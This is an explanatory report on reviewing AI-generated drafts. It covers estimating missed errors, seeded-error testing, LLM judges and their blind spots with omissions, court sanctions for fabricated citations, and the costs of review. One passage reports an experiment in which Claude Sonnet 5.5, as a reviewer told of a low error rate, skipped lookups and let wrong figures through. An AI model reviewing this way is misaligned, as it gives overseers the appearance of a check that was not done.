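Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four of the 40 escaped both. Anna's own catch rate is 30 ÷ 40 = 75%. These rates are per error, and a draft with several errors is harder to clear completely. If catches are independent, a reviewer who catches 75% of errors will find all three errors in a draft only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

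The formula assumes that Ben is equally likely to find an error whether or not Anna found it. That is seldom true, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the drafts also contain 20 plausible misrepresentations, each citing a real case on the right topic, and neither reviewer opens those cases. The true total is now 60, but the counts are still 30, 24 and 18, so the formula still gives 40. Anna's real catch rate is 50%, and both reviewers missed 24 errors instead of four.

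The estimate is also too low when the reviewers both catch most of the easy errors but only a few of the hard ones, because their lists then overlap more than they would by chance. A large overlap may therefore mean only that both reviewers notice the same things, not that they were thorough.

Experiments with image labelling show that people can share such a weakness. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgments generally lowered the miss rate, but not when only 10% of the images contained the target. With three people, a majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is each person's chance of being right. If p is 0.4 for a rare target, the majority is right only about 35% of the time. Two reviewers who combine their lists of errors avoid this problem because only one of them has to report an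 error, but they still miss whatever both overlook.

Even people whose only task is to find errors find quite different ones. Zhou and colleagues had two annotators mark the errors in the same 33 notes. Together they marked 329 errors, but only 171 of those were marked by both. If each found about 250, the formula gives a total of about 365, so both missed roughly 36. Most of the errors that only one annotator marked were small changes to ordinary English, but 32 concerned clinical information.

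The estimate can also be too high. If Anna checks the figures while Ben checks the citations, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will give far too high a total. The same happens if one of them marks correct passages as errors. Both should therefore check the whole text using the same written definition of an error, and a third person should confirm each finding before anyone calculates the total.

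A team can test the assumption about shared blind spots by planting a few plausible misrepresentations in the drafts before Anna and Ben read them. The team leaves these planted errors out of the formula. If the two reviewers together find only three of ten planted errors, they have probably missed many of the real misrepresentations too, and the team should not rely on the estimate of 40.

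## Helping reviewers find more errors

A team that knows its catch rate can try to raise it by changing how reviewers check each draft, or by having software check drafts before anyone reads them. The team can tell whether a change worked by measuring the rate with seeded errors before and after.

### Linking each claim to its source

A reviewer who has to search for the source of every sentence will probably check fewer sentences. Drafting software can link each claim to the passage behind it, such as a page of the judgment, a moment in the recording or a cell in the ledger. The reviewer reads the passage and records a verdict. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled each sentence of an AI answer as supported by the reference text, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it, or supplementary. A review form should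 include "not mentioned", because a passage on the right topic can seem to support a claim it doesn't contain.

Links to the exact passages mainly save time. If they cut the reading for the 30-case brief discussed earlier from ten minutes per case to six, the lawyer would finish two hours sooner. But if a language model writes the links, some may be wrong, so the software should instead find each passage by searching the source and display its exact words.

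When the draft leaves out a fact, no link leads the reviewer to it. The software can highlight the parts of the source record that nothing in the draft links to, so the reviewer can check them for anything important.

### Forming a judgment before seeing the draft

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, of how people use AI advice about skin conditions. Nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, worked with a tool that suggested a diagnosis and explained its reasoning. People deferred to the suggestion more if they saw it before forming their own view. Even physicians did this, and they deferred particularly strongly when they saw the model's explanation first.

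Columbia DBMI gives no figure for this effect, but it reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, so their extra deference may not have led to many more wrong diagnoses. Laypeople were much more vulnerable. The explanations improved their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, which is a reason to be careful about assigning review to the most junior person available.

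Reviewers can also form their own judgment before seeing the AI's, although checking a draft is a different task from diagnosing a skin condition. A lawyer can open a cited case and write one sentence on what it decided before reading the brief's description of it. An accountant can work out from the accounts whether profit rose or fell before opening the summary. Review software can enforce this order by hiding the draft until the reviewer has entered their findings. This takes up some of the time saved by drafting with AI, so it makes most sense for the few claims that could do serious harm.

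### Requiring a lookup for high-risk claims

People may not look at the evidence even when they have it at hand. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong interpretation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

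Software can block approval until the reviewer has looked up certain claims, such as doses, allergies, legal authorities and loan limits. For a dose, it can hide the figure in the draft, prompt the reviewer to enter the dose from the recording, and compare the two, instead of offering a tick box.

The list of compulsory lookups has to be short. If a reply to a patient takes three minutes to review and the software adds three lookups of 30 seconds each, reviewing sixty replies takes four and a half hours instead of three. If a clinic can't spare the extra time, its reviewers will rush the lookups.

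### Confidence signals and the trial with 72 physicians

Software can also mark the drafts or passages that are most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly dividing 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. Both groups assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

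The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. For each case, they saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour as well, both based on the average of three language models from different families. Reviewers then scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

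The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the interval is wide enough that the effect could be quite small. This average covers all six cases, so if the signals helped only on the three with wrong advice, the gain on those was about 15 points. Because one group received both the benchmark figure and the case-by-case signals, the trial can't show which of them helped. As in the earlier trial, the scores measure reasoning, not the share of errors caught.

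The trial's abstract does not report what happened when the signal was wrong, such as when a flawed recommendation had a green light. A hospital would need to know this before relying on such signals, because a false green light gives the physician a second reason to accept the error. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

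A team considering confidence signals should test how reviewers respond when the signal is wrong. It can show a green light on some drafts with planted errors and a red light on some sound drafts, then compare the results with those of reviewers who see no signal. It should also check the drafts with false green lights separately, because an average across all drafts could hide a large drop in the share of errors caught there.

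### Adding a second reader

If one reader catches 60% of errors and a second catches 60% of those left, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). The real gain is usually smaller, because readers tend to miss the same errors.

Giving the readers different tasks should reduce this overlap. One can check each claim in the draft against the source, while the other goes through the source looking for anything the draft omits. This works for everyday review but not for the estimate of total errors described earlier.

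It may also help if the second reader has a different background from the first. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, asked clinicians, patients, carers and others to find errors in mental health chatbots' replies. Patients averaged an F1 score of 62.3%, against 42.6% for licensed mental health providers. The comparison is weak because it includes only 17 patients and nine providers, and the researchers had excluded annotators with very low scores. But it is a reason not to assume that the best second reader is always another clinician. A patient might notice that a reply does not answer the question, though a clinician still has to check any dose it mentions.

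### Automated screening before human review

Software can check every draft in seconds and show reviewers where to look. The simplest screening tool, citation lookup, extracts each citation, searches a database for it, and compares the name, court and date. Like a manual search, it catches invented cases but not misrepresentations of real ones.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that checks AI-generated reports on damaged medical devices against the source data. It compares dates, identifiers and numbers by fixed rules, so it accepts "2024-11-03" and "03.11.2024" as the same date but flags an identifier that does not match. For ordinary sentences, it converts the draft and the source into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close the two meanings are. A person reviews anything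 the system can't resolve.

The system detected over 83% of hallucinations in structured details and 72% of invented statements in free text. Reports also took 30% less time to create. However, these results come from only one specialised kind of report. Similarity scores can miss small changes that matter, because "the patient has chest pain" and "the patient has no chest pain" share most of their meaning. Number matching that ignores context would also miss some errors, such as the wrong-year profit in the Larkmoor example.

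An LLM judge is a language model that checks text written by a language model. It receives the draft, usually with the source, and an instruction to report errors or give a score. It can assess questions that no fixed rule covers, such as whether a paragraph of a court judgment supports an argument.

### Recall and false alarms

A screening tool's recall is the share of faulty texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound texts it flags. Neither figure is much use alone, because a tool could achieve perfect recall by flagging every text or avoid false alarms by flagging none.

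In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Qwen3-32B, to flag hallucinations in peer reviews of conference papers, using reviews in which they had planted hallucinations. They then tested it on 1,161 real reviews from another AI conference. By annotating these reviews by hand, they had found 20 hallucinations, meaning claims that the reviewed paper contradicted or did not support. The model flagged all 20 (100% recall), along with 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 252 of 1,141. A person would therefore have to read about 272 reviews instead of 1,161 and would still see every known hallucination.

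The setting was not legal, clinical or financial, and Lin and colleagues caution that their detector may not work in other fields without adaptation. Twenty errors is also a small sample, and the 95% Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from about 84% to 100%. The count excludes any hallucinations that the annotators missed.

The saving was large partly because errors were rare. If a tool with the same recall and false-alarm rate screened 1,000 clinical notes, 300 of which contained errors, it would flag all 300 plus about 155 sound notes, leaving clinicians to read 455. A clinic therefore saves less reading when its scribe makes errors in more notes.

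General-purpose tools did much worse than the specially trained model. Four existing checkers correctly judged whether a whole review contained a planted hallucination 51% or 52% of the time, little better than guessing. GPT-5.2 found 89% of the faulty reviews, but only 55% of its flags were correct. If half the reviews had no planted hallucination, it would have wrongly flagged about 73% of those. Reviewers who receive that many false alarms may soon stop taking flags seriously.

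Even the trained model raised some false alarms when a reviewer repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper, because it treated the claim as the reviewer's own error. A legal brief that quotes an opponent's false statement to rebut it could cause the same problem.

Buyers should also ask whether a vendor tested its tool on planted or natural errors. Chen and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F1 score of 99.6% on hallucinations researchers had told a model to produce, but only 66% to 69% on natural ones. A firm can test a tool on the real errors it has collected for seeding, along with some drafts without errors.

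### What LLM judges miss

Hussain and colleagues tested language models as judges of mental health chatbot replies. GPT-5 caught 15.4% of the hallucinations, GPT-4o-mini caught 9.3%, and OpenAI's o3 caught 7.6%. A hallucination can be as blatant as recommending "Anxiolyze-500", a drug that does not exist. GPT-5 was still 93.6% accurate overall, because most replies were sound and it seldom flagged those. Only about 2% of the replies contained a hallucination, so a program that flagged nothing would have been about 98% accurate.

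All three models now have successors, and the task was unusually hard because a chatbot's reply has no source record, so the judges had to rely on what they had learned in training. Chen and colleagues found that a simple LLM judge was competitive with more specialised detectors when it could compare the answer with reference documents. Firms should therefore give a judge the source whenever they can.

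But a source doesn't help much with omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) created 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair had a complete note and a flawed one, in which they had removed, added or altered information. Eight versions of an LLM judge then scored each note against the transcript. They gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

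Fox and colleagues suggest that the judge has no text to examine when a note omits something. Rewording the instruction, asking eight times and optimising the prompt automatically did not solve the problem. Some versions flagged more notes, but they also flagged complete ones. The researchers got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each appeared in the note.

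| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives a score, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Judge answers yes or no, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Lists facts and checks each, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists facts and checks each, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last method still missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. Suppose 180 of 1,000 notes have an omission, the share physicians reported in Taylor's pilot. At these rates, the method would flag about 66 of them, miss 114 and raise about 51 false alarms. The result may differ on real notes, because the flagging thresholds from this test did not transfer to notes from commercial scribes. Both methods that list facts also performed poorly when a note left out the main statement of a fact but still referred to the fact elsewhere, for example when the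 examination section omits a finding that the diagnosis mentions.

In Hussain's results, GPT-5 caught 71.8% of the omissions, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct.

People also miss omissions, though perhaps no more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That study used only four flawed messages, so the comparison is tentative. For now, an LLM judge finding no omissions doesn't justify skipping the human search for them. The list of facts may be more useful to a clinician than the judge's verdict, because the clinician can go through it and decide which missing facts matter.

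### Shared blind spots and clean reports

A second model may not provide an independent check, because language models learn from much of the same text and the judge may assign high probability to the same false statements as the model that wrote them. Fluent writing can also raise a judge's score. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) gave four judge models 142 clinical answers that experts had scored as failures. Each judge received the case and the correct diagnosis, yet GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of the failures. HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialised medical model, passed all 138 for which it produced a valid score, and it also tended to favour its own answers.

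The four judges were small or older models, so stronger ones may do better. The results still show that medical specialisation does not make a model a strict judge, and that having the right answer does not ensure it will mark down a wrong one. Extra rounds of AI review with similar models may repeat the same mistake, as they did for the lawyer who relied on three. Citation lookup and exact comparison complement a language model better because their results don't depend on how plausible the text sounds.

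Screening can also change how people read. *Black Box Warning* quotes research from aviation suggesting that people who receive automated cues are less likely to look for other information. A report of "no problems found" may have this effect on a reviewer. For example, suppose reviewers working alone catch 70 of 100 faulty drafts. A tool then flags 60 of the 100, and reviewers correct 54 of those. If they still catch 70% of the other 40, the total rises to 82. If the clean reports make them skim and they catch only 30%, the total is 66, which is fewer than they caught without the tool.

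It may help to word the tool's report so that reviewers can see what is left to do, for example "All 14 citations exist; nobody has checked whether they support the argument." The team could also show the report only after the reviewer has finished a first reading. To find out whether reviewers still catch errors the tool cannot detect, the team should plant some.

### After a catch

An error caught in review is evidence about the tool as well as the draft. For example, a doctor who finds a physical examination in the AI-generated note of a telephone consultation learns that the tool can record examinations that never took place.

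1. Correct the text. The doctor deletes the examination, moves anything the patient described into the history, and rereads the whole note, because the diagnosis or plan may refer to the false findings.
2. Look for the same error in earlier outputs. The clinic searches its other telephone notes for examination sections, starting with those that used the same version of the scribe. If it finds more, it corrects them, traces any referrals or summaries that copied the false findings, and tells the people who relied on them.
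3. Record the type of error. The entry should say whether it was a fabrication, misrepresentation or omission, and give the tool's version, the source record, and the check that found it. "AI mistake" is too vague to reveal a pattern. The clinic should keep the original draft as well, so that it can use the error in later tests.
4. Change the prompt, the source or the tool. The clinic could instruct the scribe to leave out the examination section for telephone calls. If the scribe can't tell how the consultation took place, the clinic has to supply that information. If the error continues, the clinic can stop using the scribe for telephone calls or replace it.

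Changing the source is often the best choice when the model has been filling in information the source lacks. Sigloch and Benzmüller block their system from writing about a damaged device until it has the device's category and either its type and serial number or a description of the damage and the party involved. If the text contains a safety-critical term, the system must also have the type of failure and the risk class. A law firm could similarly stop its software from drafting an argument until someone has supplied the judgments to base it on.

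Changes to the prompt need testing because an instruction that sounds sensible may do little or cause new errors. For example, if the clinic's instruction is too broad, the scribe may start omitting examinations that took place from notes for in-person visits. Before adopting the change, the clinic should run the new prompt on the saved consultations that produced errors and a sample that produced sound notes, then check both sets for new errors.

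## What missed errors cost and what review costs

Careful review takes paid hours, so an organisation needs to know what missed errors cost to decide how much review to pay for. Court cases show these costs most clearly, because judges publish the error, the penalty and sometimes the opposing side's legal fees.

### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, from error to bill

Flycatcher, a toy company, sued Affable Avenue and other businesses for trademark infringement and unfair competition. On 20 June 2025, Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, asked the court in New York to dismiss the claims. His brief, mentioned earlier, cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist, despite three rounds of AI review. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla recounts Feldman's explanation that he didn't have time to visit a law library, where he could have looked up the cases in Westlaw or Lexis,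 and had searched with Google instead.

Two days after the filing, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. At that point, the mistake might still have had only minor consequences. Feldman replied that he could not verify some citations, asked MacMull to check his new draft, and falsely claimed to have told the court. MacMull wrote to the judge on 26 June. Feldman's written explanation to the judge contained a false quotation from *Mata v. Avianca*, and a reply brief he proposed in August cited another nonexistent case.

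On 5 February 2026, the judge struck out Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments. She called the continuing pattern of behaviour by its lawyer, Feldman, a significant reason for her decision. The 14 invented cases alone would probably not have led to a default judgment.

MacMull then asked for $43,086.59 in fees and costs, at $575 an hour. In October, the judge cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman, who practises alone, had limited means, and ordered him to pay $38,877.59, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). This implies that MacMull claimed about 73 hours of work, including the time he spent on the fee application. A full check of 60 cases would take 11 hours at the eleven minutes per case assumed earlier for a brief, and would cost about $6,300 at MacMull's rate.

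The $38,877.59 is only part of the total. The judge postponed setting the damages Affable owes Flycatcher until she has dealt with the other defendants. Affable also bears its own legal costs. The court spent time on a hearing and a 33-page opinion.

### How typical the penalty is

Few lawyers pay as much as Feldman. Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database as of October 2026, but only 158 (27%) record an amount. The median is $3,000, about one-thirteenth of Feldman's bill, and 69 amounts are $5,000 or more. These amounts include both penalties and awards of the opponent's fees, but they are roughly in line with the usual range for sanctions of $1,500 to $5,000 that Judge Dunst in New York gave, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

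The largest amount in Vaquill's count, $110,204.38, comes from a family dispute over a winery in Oregon. A lawyer from another state filed a brief with more than 20 fake citations and quotations. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) shows that only $15,500 of the total was a penalty and the other $94,704.38 was costs and lawyers' fees. The judge ordered the local lawyer to pay 15% of the costs and fees because he had not taken a meaningful part in the case.

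Many decisions impose no payment. An early 2026 version of Charlotin's database lists 50 decisions from 9 to 23 January, in several countries. Twenty-one include a warning, and three give an amount: $7,000, $500 and 3,000 Israeli shekels. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counts 97 monetary sanctions among 524 American entries for 2025 (19%) and 58 among 668 for 2026 up to late July (9%). The 2026 share may rise as judges decide pending cases. Both counts include people without lawyers, whom judges may treat more leniently.

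The amounts also leave out damage to careers. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries. The government lawyer in North Carolina who redrafted his lost brief with AI announced his resignation in March 2026 after 30 years of practice, according to National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*.

A lawyer's response after an error is found can affect the cost as much as the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. A firm should therefore decide in advance who will look up a disputed citation and who will tell the court.

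Published totals are a poor guide to these costs. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* puts American penalties at about $145,000 for the first quarter of 2026. Four figures in the article account for almost all of that: $109,700 in Oregon, $30,000 from the Sixth Circuit, $5,000 for January and $250 for February. But the February figure leaves out the $2,500 penalty in *Fletcher* and the $25,000 that a California federal court awarded that month. Estimates of worldwide losses, such as the US$67 billion that Ghani attributes to unnamed studies, are even less useful. A total should be used in a budget only if readers can trace which losses it includes and how they were valued.

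### Clients, opponents and courts

Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. The law generally binds clients to what their lawyers file, as Failla noted when she entered judgment against Affable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would be a malpractice suit against Feldman. Such a suit might fail, because a client usually has to show that it would have done better with a competent lawyer. Affable would also have to collect any damages, and Feldman's limited means had already reduced the fee award.

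A client may not know that their lawyer's use of AI has caused a problem. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) reproduces a judge's finding in *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, an Alabama case that ended in $47,000 of sanctions, that the lawyer had not told his client about the trouble his use of AI had caused in her family's business litigation. The law firm had paid for the AI and encouraged its lawyers to use it, and the judge also criticised the firm for not explaining how it had enforced any policy on responsible use.

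Clients also face smaller consequences. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an October 2025 order that let a defendant refile a motion without its hallucinated cases but barred the defendant from adding new authorities or arguments in their place. In January decisions listed in Charlotin's database, one Israeli court dismissed a claim, and another refused to award a winning party its legal costs.

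When a court filing contains AI errors, the opposing party pays to answer it and may recover the money later. An Oregon appeals court awarded $8,044, or about $1,340 per citation, for the time spent answering a brief with six fake citations (Mealey's, *Oregon Panel Awards $8,044 In Attorney Fees For Responding To Fake Cites*, 2026). A $25,000 award in California reimbursed a lawyer for answering a faulty motion and the further motions it led to (Sawicki, *Calif. Atty Wins $25K Fee Sanction Over AI Errors*, 2026). In *Noland*, however, the other side got nothing towards its fees, although the lawyer had to pay $10,000 after 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief turned out to be fabricated.

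In an Alabama bankruptcy case, *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic*, one of the largest American law firms paid more than $55,000 in opposing lawyers' fees after one of its lawyers filed invented quotations and misrepresented cases. The firm then wrote a new cite-checking policy and trained its partners at their retreat in October 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Under the policy, lawyers may not delegate the duty to check citations or to confirm that another lawyer on the case has checked them. In addition to the fees, the firm lost the hours its partners spent in training.

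Nobody reimburses courts for most of the time they spend on false citations. In *Flycatcher*, the judge said MacMull's investigation had saved the court substantial time and rejected Feldman's argument that it had been unnecessary. Awards like the one in that case may encourage other lawyers to check their opponents' citations.

### Patients and insurance

The cost of missed errors is harder to estimate in medicine. The studies of scribes and drafted replies described earlier measured errors in drafts or simulations, not injuries. In Taylor's pilot, for instance, the physicians who reported potentially serious errors had caught them and could correct them. To estimate the cost of a missed error, a hospital would also need to know how often someone acts on it, how often that injures the patient and what the injury costs. It can start by recording, for each incident report and complaint, whether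 AI drafted the text involved.

Professional liability insurance may cover part of a loss. It generally covers claims by clients or patients, but policies often exclude fines and court sanctions. An organisation should ask its insurer four questions in writing. Does the policy cover work drafted with AI? Does cover depend on human review, and if so, what records would prove it? Would the insurer pay an opponent's fees, as in *Flycatcher*, or treat them as a sanction? How quickly must the organisation report an error after finding it? Insurance does not prevent the harm, and an organisation with a $10,000 deductible would itself pay most of the amounts in Charlotin's database.

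### What checking takes out of a clinician's day

Time spent on review reduces the time that AI drafting saves, sometimes to nothing. In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth presented an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, comparing AI drafts with the replies clinicians had written. Many drafts were too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, or left out a necessary question. When a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug reported constant nausea, the AI draft gave dietary advice, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

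Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that physicians may take longer to edit an AI draft than to write the reply themselves. The researchers inferred this from how much the drafts differed from the real replies. They did not measure editing time but plan to. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on short messages. He guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when physicians change less than 30% of the text. A clinic could check whether drafts save time by timing replies with and without them.

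Many drafts also go unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined software logs for 75 staff at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Utilisation of the drafts was 19.4% overall, and changes to the prompt raised it from 12% to 20%. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If staff glance at each of those drafts for 20 seconds (an illustrative figure), they spend about four and a half hours on them for every 1,000 messages received. Turnaround time, which measures how soon a message is dealt with rather than how long people work on it, fell by 6.76%, while the number of steps staff took rose slightly.

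The easiest improvement is to stop generating drafts for messages that need no reply, which saves reading time without making any review less thorough.

### Trust and checking effort in *Counting the Bandages*

Measuring only the time saved can make careless review look efficient. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that any claim about time saved should also include how many extra errors get through. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. Over 100 tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, or 600 minutes for each extra error, so it is worth using only if a missed error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

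Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants worked on a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner on average than those without GPT-4, but 60% of their answers were correct, compared with 84.5% for the other group. They therefore saved about 47 minutes for each additional wrong answer (11.5 ÷ 0.245). Few clients would accept a wrong answer to save 47 minutes.

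He also tested how trust affects checking, using AI models as reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' filings. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions set each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours, so checking all nine figures counted as 27 minutes. Checking them all saves time on average when more than 4.5% of the briefs contain an error (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes).

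In one part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a planted error. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it checked at least part of every draft and no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the times given in the instructions, the model saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work. It corrected the error in every review where it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the misses came from lines it didn't look up.

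Lijo warned the model to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, but this did not solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. When he told it nothing about the drafter's reliability in a separate test, it checked every figure in all 20 drafts.

The experiment comes from a single-author preprint and used one model, whose instructions stated the costs. It gives a firm that uses an LLM judge a good reason not to give the judge a vendor's error rate, but it doesn't show how a lawyer or an accountant would react to one. A firm could test this by telling some of its reviewers a measured error rate, telling others nothing, and comparing the share of planted errors each group catches.

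Lijo's mathematical model also gives an error rate below which checking is not worthwhile. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, κ the average time needed to find an error, R the time to repair it, and c the time lost if someone misses it. The first minute of checking has a probability of about q/κ of finding an error, which would save c − R minutes. That minute is worthwhile if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1, so q must be above κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%.

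But a team can't know that a tool is below the threshold without checking its drafts. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.85%, the team would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors, then do the same for each other kind of task.

### When a longer review pays

The following calculation uses illustrative inputs to compare a quick review with a thorough one. A department produces 1,000 drafts, 5% of them contain an error, and a reviewer's time costs $120 an hour.

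| | 4 minutes per draft | 10 minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Catch rate | One third | 90% |
| Faulty drafts corrected | About 17 | 45 |
| Faulty drafts missed | About 33 | 5 |

The thorough review costs $12,000 more and catches about 28 more faulty drafts, at about $424 each. It is worth the money if a missed error costs more than $424 on average, including the many that do no harm. The catch rate of one third matches the average in Biro's simulation, but the 90% rate is only a target that six more minutes may not achieve, so a team should measure both rates before relying on the result.

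For other inputs, the cost of an extra catch is

extra review cost per draft ÷ (error rate × increase in catch rate) = $12 ÷ (0.05 × 0.567) ≈ $424.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost of each extra catch |
|---|---|
| 20% of drafts contain an error | $106 |
| 1% of drafts contain an error | About $2,100 |
| 0.1% of drafts contain an error | About $21,200 |
| The longer review raises 190 more false alarms, each taking 15 minutes to clear | $625 |
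| The longer review introduces an error into 1% of the sound drafts | $637 |

Rarer errors have the largest effect, because reviewers read more sound drafts for each error they correct. The false alarms add $5,700 to the cost. In the last row, reviewers introduce 9 or 10 new errors, so the extra $12,000 removes a net total of only about 19 errors.

For an internal market summary, a missed error might cost $30 in staff time to correct, so the longer review would be a waste of money. For a court brief, the longer review would be justified on penalties alone if courts imposed the median recorded payment of $3,000 for more than about 14% of missed errors (424 ÷ 3,000). Nobody knows the true share, since many errors go unnoticed. A firm that counts only its own penalties will review too little, because clients and opponents bear much of the loss. Lawyers have to verify what they file whether or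 not it saves them money.

A rare but very expensive error can raise the average cost of a missed error enough to justify the longer review. Suppose one missed error in 1,000 costs $2 million and the others cost $100 each. The average is then about $2,100, well above the break-even point of $424. But the extra 28 catches would prevent a $2 million loss only about once in 35 batches of 1,000 drafts, so a department producing one batch a year could pay for the longer review for decades without preventing one. If only one missed error in 10,000 costs $2 million, the average falls to about $300 and the longer review costs more than it saves. An organisation that could not survive a $2 million loss should still consider the longer review, because the average doesn't account for the harm of going out of business.

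The department can review some drafts for longer than others. Suppose software flags 200 of the 1,000 drafts, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. Every draft gets at least the four-minute review. Spending six more minutes on each flagged draft costs $2,400 in total and catches about 23 more errors, at $106 each. Spending six more minutes on each of the other 800 costs $9,600 and catches about six more, at roughly $1,700 each. If a missed error costs $1,000 on average, the department should give the longer review only to the flagged drafts. If it costs $2,100, as in the example with one catastrophe per 1,000 missed errors, the longer review is worth its cost for every draft.
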